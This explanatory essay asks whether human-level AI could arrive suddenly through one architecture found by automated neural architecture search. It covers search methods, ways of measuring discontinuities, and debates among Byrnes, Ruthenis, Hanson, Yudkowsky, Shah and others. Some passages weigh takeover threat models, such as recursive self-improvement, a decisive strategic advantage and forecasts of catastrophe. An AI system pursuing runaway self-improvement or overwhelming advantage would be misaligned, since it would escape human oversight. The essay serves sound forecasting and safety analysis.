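# Whether human-level AI could arrive suddenly through one discovered architecture

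## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasters disagree about whether such a system will follow a run of slightly weaker ones or arrive with little warning. In one version of the sudden arrival, a laboratory runs a very large automated search over possible designs for neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. One of the designs, once trained with enough computing power, is a human-level AI, although no system built before the search came close. The scenario comes from a discussion under an issue of the Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. A commenter there imagined a search costing $1 billion, and Shah doubted that it could happen that way.

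### What an architecture is

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a long series of simple operations. Its architecture is the plan of its layers, the operations in them, and the connections that carry numbers between operations. Many of the operations contain adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little, without changing the architecture, until the outputs fit the examples in the training data.

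What a finished system can do therefore depends on its architecture and its weights. The weights depend in turn on the data, the training method (the rule for adjusting the weights, the number of passes through the data and similar settings) and the computing power that the developer uses. In the scenario, the architecture causes the jump, but that kind of cause is hard to establish. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, complained that researchers were training their newly found architectures with different settings, which made it difficult to tell what each search method had contributed. To fix this, they trained every architecture with the same settings. Anyone who claims that an architecture caused a leap needs a similar control, because more data or computing power could cause one too.

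### How an automated search works

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a good architecture. A program proposes candidates, trains them or estimates how well they would do, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The idea goes back at least to the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only after a paper by Zoph and Le in 2017, according to White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field. They state the problem like this. Given a set of architectures $A$, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget, find the architecture $a$ that solves

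$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which holds the architecture fixed and looks for the weights $w$ that minimize the error on the training data, $L_{\text{train}}$. The left-hand part is the search, which compares the trained networks by their error on validation data, examples kept out of training. NAS takes a lot of compute because training is nested inside the search. In the simplest version, every candidate architecture needs its own training run.

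An earlier survey of the same name, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divided the work into a search space, a search method and an evaluation, and recent papers such as *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) still treat that division as standard. (It fits poorly where a method trains one large network that contains all the candidates, because searching and evaluating then happen together.)

The search space is the set of architectures that a given search is able to propose. For a small example, take a network that repeats one block many times. The block has four points, with a connection from each point to every later one, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations:

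- drop the connection
- pass the numbers on unchanged
- apply a filter that covers one pixel at a time (a 1-by-1 convolution)
- apply a filter that covers a 3-by-3 patch (a 3-by-3 convolution)
- average the values in a 3-by-3 patch

Dong and Yang built a space of image-recognition networks with five choices for each of six connections, and trained all 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. Some of these designs describe the same network, as an example in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) shows, so there are fewer than 15,625 distinct networks.

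Most search spaces are far larger. White, Safari and colleagues give a range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰. They also explain that searching a small space of trusted parts finds something good quickly but has little chance of finding anything new, while a space of more primitive parts allows more novelty but takes longer to search. Either way, the search cannot return a design from outside its space. That limit is weaker when a language model writes the architecture as program code. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the reachable space in that case as essentially unbounded.

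The search method is the rule for choosing which designs to try. Local search makes small edits to the candidates it already has and keeps the improvements. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) describes the simplest form, which starts from a random design, trains all of its neighbours, moves to the best one, and repeats for as long as the score improves. A neighbour is usually a design that differs by one operation or one connection. In the small space above, each of the six connections could carry any of four other operations, so every design has 24 neighbours.

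Suppose the current design scores 70 out of 100. The table lists the best of the four replacements on each connection, with invented scores.

| Connection | Operation now | Best replacement | Score after that edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3-by-3 convolution | 1-by-1 convolution | 68 |
| 1 to 3 | drop | pass on unchanged | 71 |
| 1 to 4 | drop | pass on unchanged | 74 |
| 2 to 3 | 1-by-1 convolution | 3-by-3 convolution | 72 |
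| 2 to 4 | drop | average | 69 |
| 3 to 4 | average | 3-by-3 convolution | 73 |

The search makes only the edit to the connection from 1 to 4, which brings its score to 74. It leaves out the edit that scored 73 because the combined effect of the two is still unknown. It then considers the new design's 24 neighbours, four of which it has already scored, and trains the other 20. Eventually it reaches a local optimum, a design that no single edit improves, though better designs may exist elsewhere, perhaps only two edits away. The search can then stop, restart from another random design, or continue from the second-best design it has found.

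Random search draws designs at random from the space and keeps the best. Researchers use it as a baseline because a more sophisticated method has no advantage if it does no better with the same number of training runs. The step in the table took 25 training runs, counting the starting design. Twenty-five different designs drawn at random would have a 25 in 15,625 chance, or 0.16 percent, of including any particular design. The success of random search depends only on the share of good designs in the space, not on which designs are next to each other. Local search does depend on this arrangement, as do many more elaborate methods, including evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs and makes new ones by altering or recombining the old.

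The remaining part of the search is evaluating the candidates. Training each one fully gives the most direct score, but this takes so much computation that many searches use estimates instead, for instance by extrapolating from the early part of a training run or by sharing weights among similar candidates. Even full training gives a somewhat noisy score, because the result varies with the random starting weights. A laboratory that judged its candidates on short runs could miss a design whose merits appear only after long training, so the scenario requires a good evaluation method as well as a good design.

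### Measuring a jump

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the trend before it. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large.

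The same 200 units can be unremarkable in a faster field. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, they would amount to ten years of progress, and the discontinuity would be only five years. The result also depends heavily on judgment. As AI Impacts explains in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, someone has to decide whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and in which year it began. The group calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. An outlying point is less surprising when the earlier data are sparse or ragged.

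The number of human-level AI systems will go from zero to one on some particular day however gradual the approach, so that jump is trivial. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes such first steps from breaks in an ongoing trend. A jump is informative only if it occurs in a measure on which earlier systems had already made progress, such as the error rate on a test or the range of tasks a system can do.

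### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can describe a jump within one search, where the best candidate so far is mediocre and the next is far better. It can also describe a jump in the world's best system, where a new system is far better than anything built before. Or it can describe a fast change afterwards in the economy or the balance of power.

Capability can jump relative to what the world already had without jumping within the search, and vice versa. The commenter who proposed the scenario to Shah pointed out that capability might rise gradually during the search, with near misses (architectures almost as capable as the one sought) turning up before the human-level design. The world would still see a jump, because the near misses would have come out of the same search and nobody would have had anything like them earlier. Conversely, a search that starts from random designs may improve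 suddenly by its own standards and still end below what people had already designed by hand.

Takeoff means fast change in the world after human-level AI arrives. FOOM refers to the extreme case, in which one AI system rises very quickly from modest to overwhelming capability. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration. He proposed an economic test for the slow version, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against using output as the measure.

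Shah noted that the sudden arrival of human-level AI would not be enough for a fast takeoff under a test of that kind. The system would also have to become capable enough, very quickly, to double economic output in a short time. Change can also be fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the forecast it discusses, by Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

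Evidence about searches and past architectures is mainly relevant to the jump within one search and the jump in the world's best system, and only weakly relevant to how fast the world would change afterwards.

### Why the answer matters, and what could inform it

If weaker systems come first, people can see what goes wrong with them and have time to fix it. Most of Shah's optimism depends on such warning signs. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at around 90 percent, even without extra effort from people who work on protecting the long-term future. If takeoff were discontinuous, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, but said he was much less sure of that figure than of his others. A jump could also let a small group take the lead. AI Impacts holds that a decisive strategic advantage for one party arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the case for planning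 around that outcome depends on how likely a discontinuity is. The question also affects how far trends can be trusted. The commenter distrusted them, arguing that data from before 2011 would have given no hint of the rise of deep learning. Shah answered that the amount of computing power going into deep learning changed in 2012, and that a trend plotted against computing power instead of calendar years would probably have held up fairly well.

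The arguments come first. One is that intelligence might rest on a single discoverable idea, and the reply is that small steps cannot find a design whose neighbours all fail. Simple mathematical models of search show what follows from a given assumption about the space of designs, but not whether real spaces fit that assumption. Part of the missing evidence comes from search spaces in which researchers have trained every design. Anyone can look up the best design in such a space, check how good its neighbours are and count the starting points from which local search would reach it, but these spaces are small and their tasks modest. Large searches cover much bigger spaces but only sample them, and a comparison with random search can separate what the method gained from what chance would have given. Searches in which most candidates fail are closer to the case of a single isolated design, because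 they test whether small steps can still find improvements when most edits break the design. AI agents that write architecture code aren't limited to a fixed set of options and can make bigger edits, so their results help show whether the argument about small steps applies to a different kind of searcher. The historical record comes last. It is the most direct evidence on a jump in the best system in the world, since for each past architecture one can ask what existed just before it and how many years of earlier progress it was worth.

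## The case that one architectural idea could be enough

A sudden arrival does not depend on an automated search. A researcher with the right idea would do as well, and the people who defend the scenario at length usually have a small team in mind. Their argument has four premises:

- General intelligence rests on a small core, meaning a few ideas that one group could find and turn into a program.
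- Present AI systems lack this core.
- Systems that lack the core, or have only part of it, stay weak.
- By the time someone finds the core, the computing power to exploit it is already in place.

If all four are true, whoever completes the core could quickly go from an unremarkable prototype to a human-level system, with little warning from earlier systems.

The argument for a sudden arrival depends mostly on the claim that incomplete systems stay weak. If half of the core gave half of the ability, laboratories would build the half-finished version first, other people would use and copy it, and the complete version would be the next improvement in a series. This would be true even if the core were small and the chips were already installed. A small core limits the number of steps to human-level AI, but the last step is large only if the earlier ones achieved little.

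### A small team and a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it, has made the fullest recent statement of the argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, lack it. In his view, developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

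Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He regards it as a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and none has led to a simulation with much practical use. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has worked it out yet. For readers who doubt his account of the cortex, he points instead to the whole brain, whose design has to fit into the human genome. That one design, unmodified, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah.

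Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that does anything impressive to an AI far better than humans in nearly every field. By his account, the equivalent figure in the forecast *AI 2027* is millions of person-years. He expects this step to take at most two calendar years, and does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once the method was known. He defends the hardware estimate elsewhere, and it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

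Byrnes describes a learning algorithm, which includes the training method as well as the architecture. If the missing idea is in the training method, a search that varies only the architecture won't find it. His argument therefore supports the claim that one idea could be enough more strongly than it supports the billion-dollar search.

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, comes closer to a purely architectural version of this case. He expects that current methods will not reach human-level AI, but that someone will find an approach that does, probably in the 2030s. That approach might be a slight change to the architecture of LLMs or a new combination of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He expects everyone to be dead within a year of that discovery unless something prevents it.

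Another, older argument for a sudden rise relies on self-improvement. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky focused mostly on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and reprints Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). As Byrnes reads that report, Yudkowsky considers human brains very inefficient at research and human institutions even worse, so AI would soon do AI research much better than people and speed up its own progress.

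Byrnes thinks this emphasis on self-improvement misses the critical part. In his view, an AI that good at AI research would already have the general ability in question, and self-improvement would only shorten a period that was already short. The two routes need different evidence. Yudkowsky's loop could in principle start from a system built through many small improvements, provided that each round of improvement made the next one easier. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. Byrnes's jump doesn't require a loop, but it does require the decisive idea.

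### Is the core small?

Hanson objected in the debate that useful inventions consist of a great many pieces. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he found was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart explained how computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse to a thousand professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

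Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky asked in reply how Engelbart differed from the two cases in which a takeover of the world had succeeded. He did not mean farming or industry, and he later gave human brains as an example. Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead included "lumpy design", the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, so both agreed that lumpiness matters. Their agreement leaves open how lumpy the design of a mind is.

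Engelbart's case is weaker evidence about minds than about office software, because his tools could not learn. People had to supply every small insight, whereas a general learner could pick up many of them by itself. Byrnes similarly points out that a person operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without anyone redesigning the human brain. Even if Hanson is right that competence consists of thousands of pieces, Byrnes could still be right that a short program can acquire them.

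Still, the genome sets only a loose upper limit on the size of the brain's inherited design, so the brain does not show that the design is short. The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, but even a small part leaves room for many separate tricks. The design could therefore be compact compared with everything the brain learns and still be too big for one discovery.

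AI Impacts calls the small core "one algorithm" and lists several reasons people believe in it. One is that intelligence evolved relatively quickly. Another is that some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for the board game Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. A third is that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment. In that case, the decisive idea would already be in use, and further progress would come mostly from hardware.

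AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things before, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone is not enough to make a jump likely. It would change its mind if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that earlier investigations had missed. For now, it considers the argument weak. The other arguments in its review did not persuade it either, though it regards the question as open.

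Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely become possible many years before anyone discovers them. His examples of such delays include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and a redesigned baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He also argues that a simple core of intelligence could exist even though nobody has found it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would earn a mathematician a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody has done it. The proof may be long and intricate, or it may be elegant and hard to find. This is enough to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite strong incentives, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence is such an idea. Byrnes relies on the cortex for that claim.

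### Do present systems lack it?

Byrnes judges generality by what a system can do without help. In 2025 he pointed out that no existing AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Groups of people do this without outside help. He believes that no amount of extra training or supporting software will get LLMs there, but says he is not arguing for that belief and could be wrong.

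Ruthenis does argue for it. He thinks LLMs are competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, and at problems very close to those. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at another that a person would find equally easy. He also took the modest improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as a sign of diminishing returns, but that evidence dates from early 2025 and newer models have come out since. Ruthenis said that later advances might surprise him, and that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail.

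Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superhuman AI, though this is his impression and he cites no count. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) lists Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus among the prominent doubters. Alexander says LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may still use deep learning, but not LLMs, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

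The claim that human-level AI needs a new idea is much weaker than the claim that it will arrive suddenly. The idea might take decades to find, come in several parts, or at first work worse than the LLMs of the day. Someone who thinks current methods are insufficient can hold any of these views, so the number of experts who want a new approach does not indicate how many expect a sudden jump.

Alexander accepts the need for a new approach for the sake of argument and asks how long the wait would be. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to go on. In a simple form, if an approach has been on top for $t$ years, the chance that it stays there for at least another $r$ years is

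$$P(\text{at least } r \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t + r}$$

The chance that no replacement arrives within a further time $r$ is one half when $r = t$, the time already elapsed. It is three quarters when $r = t/3$, which leaves a 25 percent chance of a replacement within that time. The transformer, the architecture underlying today's LLMs, dates from 2017 and was nine years old when Alexander wrote. This gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the corresponding periods are sixteen years and about five. He gives the same figures.

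The calculation covers when a new approach might appear, not how large an advance it would bring. Alexander expects progress to be continuous. Laboratories already know of many proposals, but they have no reason to risk money on them while LLMs keep improving with scale, as he thought they still did in 2026. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried the proposals out. Progress would then resume where LLMs had stopped, at the same rate as before. This assumes that the winning proposal would be about as good as the system it replaces, whereas Byrnes expects it to be enormously better.

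### Do incomplete versions stay weak?

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* contains the best-known objection to the claim that human-level AI could arrive suddenly. For most things people make, a slightly worse version is easier to make, so it comes first. When many groups are competing to build a valuable technology, one of them will build the worse version and sell it. So before there is an AI that can do everything a person can, there should be one that does most of it, or does it less reliably.

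The same objection applies to software's advantages over brains. Developers can run a program faster than a person thinks, scale it up, and make as many copies as their chips can run. Byrnes counts these among the reasons AI would go quickly from human level to far beyond it. He acknowledges that a critic in Christiano's tradition would say developers could use the same advantages earlier, to compensate for the weaknesses of a system below human level. For example, a thousand fast copies of a system that is mediocre at research might produce useful results before anyone builds one that is good at it.

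Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the new kind of AI do impressive things but kept it from superhuman ability, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He says he cannot see what that obstacle would be. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could consult the roughly 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which would become much easier to use once someone understood the brain's general scheme.

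This argument rests on not being able to think of an obstacle, and nobody has built the algorithm. People often discover what limits a new machine only after they build it. Byrnes's other argument is more substantial because it gives a reason why brain-like systems might skip the stage of being useful but not yet superhuman. LLMs learn by imitating text that people wrote, which gives them a lot of human knowledge early on but, he thinks, also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from the beginning. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. He thinks anything that could keep a brain-like system from superhuman ability would likewise keep it from using language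 or doing meaningful intellectual work at all.

A program that learns a game from scratch passes through weaker levels of play first, so its progress would look like a leap only to outsiders, and only if no other program were already about as strong. AI Impacts had heard people call AlphaZero a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system, but it had not investigated the claim and noted that perhaps nobody had put much effort into that measure before.

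If LLMs keep improving, the jump from them to a human-level system will be smaller, even if that system works on entirely different principles. But better LLMs could also make the new system's early progress harder to notice, so the jump would come with less warning. Byrnes expects a new approach to attract little attention or money until it does something that LLMs can't, and that threshold rises as LLMs improve.

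AI Impacts considers another reason to expect a missing middle, which it calls "starting high". A new kind of machine is sometimes large on some measure from the beginning. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an insect-sized one first. Human-level AI might likewise start high on a measure that matters. The group replies that if the measure matters, people will already have been pursuing some broader version of it by other means. For example, a trait that transformed the economy overnight would show up as a sudden rise in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for a long time. AI Impacts also notes that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then people show that a lesser general intelligence can function. This counts against the idea that general intelligence comes only in a finished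 form, though it leaves open whether anything well below the human level would be very useful.

### A new lineage without a leap in performance

In the 2025 discussion under *A Bear Case*, one critic suggested that small improvements to LLMs might add up to human-level AI, as small changes had in evolution. Ruthenis answered that technology does not work that way. People did not invent the aeroplane by modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. A chain of small changes to a genome, or to a network's weights during training, can lead from one useful form to a very different one. He saw nothing like a genome or a set of weights connecting one technology to the next.

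Ruthenis's critics replied that steady progress doesn't require a smooth path between designs, only many separate improvements that add up. They cited a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 distinct innovations, which affected almost every part of the model and its training. Ruthenis then restated his point, arguing that the ancestors of today's best technology were often not the best technology of their own time. For example, the car replaced the horse as the best means of personal transport, but engineers developed it by combining ideas from other lines of work, not by improving horses.

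Both sides could accept this, because performance can improve smoothly even when a new technology doesn't descend from the one it replaces. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. Early mechanical refrigerators, which followed a trade in natural ice shipped from Maine, tended to contaminate the ice with ammonia. Ruthenis guessed that a new approach looks promising in theory but starts out bad, people tinker with it for years, and buyers switch when it becomes slightly better than the old one. At that point the design changes completely but performance hardly changes. Ruthenis also withdrew his claim that no continuous space connects one technology with another, and said that his concern had always been continuity of design, which he considered separate from whether capability would jump.

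A critic pointed out that his forecast of catastrophe within a year of the discovery, after roughly eight years of little progress, would require AI to improve about eight times faster than before. The critic estimated that progress sped up less than twofold when the transformer replaced earlier language models. The eightfold figure is a rough calculation, but it shows how much the new idea would have to speed up progress for the forecast to hold. Anyone who expects human-level AI to come from a neglected line of research still has to explain why its early versions would not first be only slightly better than LLMs.

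### What evolution shows

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and it works by local search. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and the variants that reproduce more become common. Every ancestor of modern humans had to survive and have children, so the human brain developed through small changes, and every design along the way worked. People who expect gradual progress think this suggests that researchers could also get there in small steps. It counts against the idea that a general intelligence needs one isolated design and that all similar designs fail.

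People who expect a sudden jump compare humans with chimpanzees. The two separated recently by evolutionary standards, and human anatomy has changed only modestly since then, yet humans have built computers and gone to the moon while chimpanzees use simple tools. Byrnes takes the small amount of evolution involved as a sign that only a little was missing. If so, developers could enormously increase what an unimpressive AI can do by making one more modest change.

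AI Impacts has two objections to this reading. The first is that natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, not rocketry or physics, and it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids by that standard. A large gap in abilities that were not selected for would not be surprising. Developers, by contrast, aim at the abilities that make humans successful, and with brains the size of a chimpanzee's they could probably get something humanlike but somewhat worse. The second objection is that human success may owe less to cleverer individuals than to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover.

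The timing of human achievements fits this second objection. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and science is only a few centuries old. Neither development came with a comparable redesign of the brain. Byrnes uses much the same fact to show how general the design is, since a brain that evolved for foraging can also do physics. But if the design existed so long before its most impressive results, much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from accumulated knowledge. An AI that can read what people have written could acquire that knowledge much faster than humans built it up, so the long delay in humans is only limited reassurance that AI would advance slowly.

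The two readings of evolution are compatible because the fossil record can show a series of small changes to our ancestors' brains even if what those brains achieved rose steeply at the end. An ancestor's survival also doesn't prove that a brain almost like ours was almost as intelligent, since the ancestor could have survived on strong legs, good eyesight and cooperation. Evolution is therefore fairly good evidence that small steps can reach general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that each step would look impressive to someone measuring intelligence.

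### Computing power already in place

If the decisive idea arrived in a world with few chips, its first versions would be small and would improve as people built more chips, as happened with the transformer. Alexander says that five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. He argues that now they have done so, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new approach could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes thinks even a graphics card would be enough.

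This is the easiest of the four premises to accept, but large amounts of hardware do not produce a jump by themselves. AI Impacts makes this point in response to the argument that, because human brains are larger than those of other apes, a modest increase in hardware might bring a disproportionate gain in ability. It answers that if more hardware were such a cheap way to get better results, developers would be using a great deal of it long before they approached human level. A sudden gain from hardware requires something else to change suddenly, such as the discovery of an algorithm that can use it.

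A developer that found the architecture through an automated search could then train it with far more computing power. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion to train 10,000 candidate architectures at $100,000 each. Spending the same sum again on the winner alone would give it 10,000 times as much computing power as it had during the search. AI Impacts discusses a more general argument, in which searching for a design takes more computation than training it, and training takes more than running it. A developer who can afford the search can therefore afford a very large training run and then a vast number of copies.

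The reply is that the copies would mostly replace software that was already nearly as good, unless the search had found a design much better than anything in use. Competing laboratories can also spend $1 billion on training their existing architectures. The budget makes a better design useful sooner, but somebody still has to find it, and Shah doubts that a search by small edits could find a design if all the similar ones perform badly.

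## The argument that small steps cannot find a fragile design

Shah's doubt began in January 2020, in the comments under Alignment Newsletter 80. A reader worried that laboratories test hundreds of things until one works, and that a single careless group could make something very dangerous that way. Shah said he would agree with more of this in a world where FOOM could happen, but he asked how anyone in that world would stumble on the correct mathematical principles of intelligence by trial and error. Another commenter, Ofer, answered with the billion-dollar search, and the two argued about it at length.

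### From the design to the research process

Ofer wanted to show that a search over a slightly new space of architectures could turn up a complicated design that worked, without anyone having to discover any principles.

Shah then dropped the word "mathematical" and named the property that he thought a FOOM needs. The design has to be fragile, which means that even a slight change stops it from working. Put in order, and with a step that he made explicit only later, his reasoning goes like this:

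1. The arrival is sudden only if nobody had a near miss beforehand.
2. If slightly altered versions of the design also worked, they would be near misses, and somebody would probably have found one first.
3. So the altered versions must fail, which makes the design fragile.
4. Local search approaches a design through similar designs that score better than the rest, and a fragile design has no such neighbours.
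5. So local search will not find it, unless it happens to start there.

Ofer answered that the same run could produce the near misses. Ofer thought a jump of this kind was especially plausible if nobody had ever run a search of that size, or if earlier searches were just as large but passed through very different designs, perhaps only because they started from different random seeds.

Shah replied that the argument also applies to the research process, because somebody still has to think of the right search to run. If machine-learning research is mostly trial and error, as Ofer believed, then it is a local search through ideas, and researchers will try similar searches before they try the successful one. Unless these all fail, one of them should produce a near miss. Ofer answered that the billion-dollar run could itself be part of this search through ideas, with a machine doing the work,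 and that it could start in a world without near misses.

Shah asked why a laboratory would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million in between. A researcher with a strong theory might have a reason to skip the cheaper experiment, but one who works by trial and error does not. AI systems were then far below human level, and extra money for architecture search had bought fairly small improvements, so Shah also asked why the next thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase in computing power would be different. If all the earlier searches had ended at much worse systems, Shah wondered whether the billion-dollar run had just been lucky. This sounded to Shah like another appeal to fragility, now in the path to the design rather than the design itself.

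The two also disagreed about whether it matters that a search runs without people. Shah set two conditions for automation to cause a jump. First, the automated system would have to be far cheaper, faster or better than the people it replaced, in which case he wondered why nobody had automated the work earlier. Second, the jump would have to come as soon as the machine took over. Otherwise the automated system becomes the new baseline, and later systems are ordinary improvements on it. He was sure that architecture search failed the second condition. Ofer pointed to GPT-2, an early language model that scaled up its predecessor, GPT. Its gains came from more data and computing power, so there were no people to replace.

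Ofer conceded that a $10 million search would almost certainly come first, and that one could even suppose a $100 million search just before the final one. But Ofer was agnostic about whether the $100 million search would have produced a near miss.

To pin down the disagreement, Ofer proposed a statement: when a laboratory creates the first human-level AI, its researchers are very unlikely to have thought, just beforehand, that they had almost no chance of doing so within 30 days. Shah had not been thinking about what researchers would believe, but he accepted the statement for most definitions of human-level AI.

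Shah also objected to how Ofer argued. Ofer had cited Mullins (2012), a review of old technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis did slightly worse than average within computing. To Shah, this showed only that past data cannot exclude a sudden jump, and he wanted a positive reason to expect one. He noted that nobody can exclude the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators will shut it down unless we build a tower to the moon, yet nobody acts on it. Requiring a positive reason is a fair standard for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't give an estimate of how likely a jump is. Estimating that requires asking how much a search gains when its budget grows tenfold.

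### Four properties that the exchange runs together

A design can be fragile without being rare. Take the small space from earlier, with five operations for each of six connections, and number the operations 0 to 4. Suppose a design works only if its six numbers add up to a multiple of five. Changing any one number then breaks a working design, so every working design is completely fragile. Yet a fifth of the space works, 3,125 designs out of 15,625, and random search needs five draws on average to find one. Local search also finds one easily, because every failing design has six working neighbours, one for each connection. Real architectures do not behave like this, but the example shows that the argument requires working designs to be rare as well as fragile.

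A design can also be rare without being fragile. Shah gave the example of an architecture with 1,000 settings and ten options for each, which makes the single best design one in $10^{1000}$. Random search would never find it. But suppose that every correct setting adds the same amount to the score, whatever the other settings are. A local search changes one random setting at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. It starts with about 100 of the 1,000 settings right, and each edit has one chance in 9,000 of correcting any particular wrong setting. After $t$ edits, the share of settings that are still wrong is on average

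$$0.9\,e^{-t/9000}$$

and the search gets the last setting right after about 66,000 edits. That is a lot of training runs, but it is a tiny number compared with $10^{1000}$. A design this rare is within reach because the score improves all along the way.

Ofer's argument about different paths concerns a third property of a design, that local search may reach it only from certain starting points. Suppose that small improvements lead to the best design from 1 percent of starting designs, and to some lesser local optimum from the other 99 percent. Ten independent runs would find the best design with a probability of 9.6 percent, and a hundred runs with a probability of 63 percent. This takes luck, but much less than starting at the design itself. Ofer likewise noted that a local search sometimes ends at a far better local optimum than most runs do, without having begun at a fragile solution.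 How sudden the result looks depends on where the other runs end. If they end just short of the best design, designs nearly as good will already exist. If they all end far below it, a lucky run could surprise everyone, even though the best design has many good neighbours.

The fourth property is a gap between the score and the ability that people care about. The score can rise smoothly while the ability stays low until the score passes a threshold. In Newsletter 80 itself, Rohin Shah described something like this. He thinks that people learn so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying factors, such as the ability to take in culture, and that almost every task requires near-human levels of them. As AI systems approach those levels, the number of tasks at which they beat people would "suddenly" shoot up, although the factors themselves had improved gradually. Shah disliked that count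 as a measure of progress, since it would register little until AI was close to human level. A person waiting for the first useful system would still experience the change as sudden. (A design whose merits appear only in large training runs could cause a similar surprise.)

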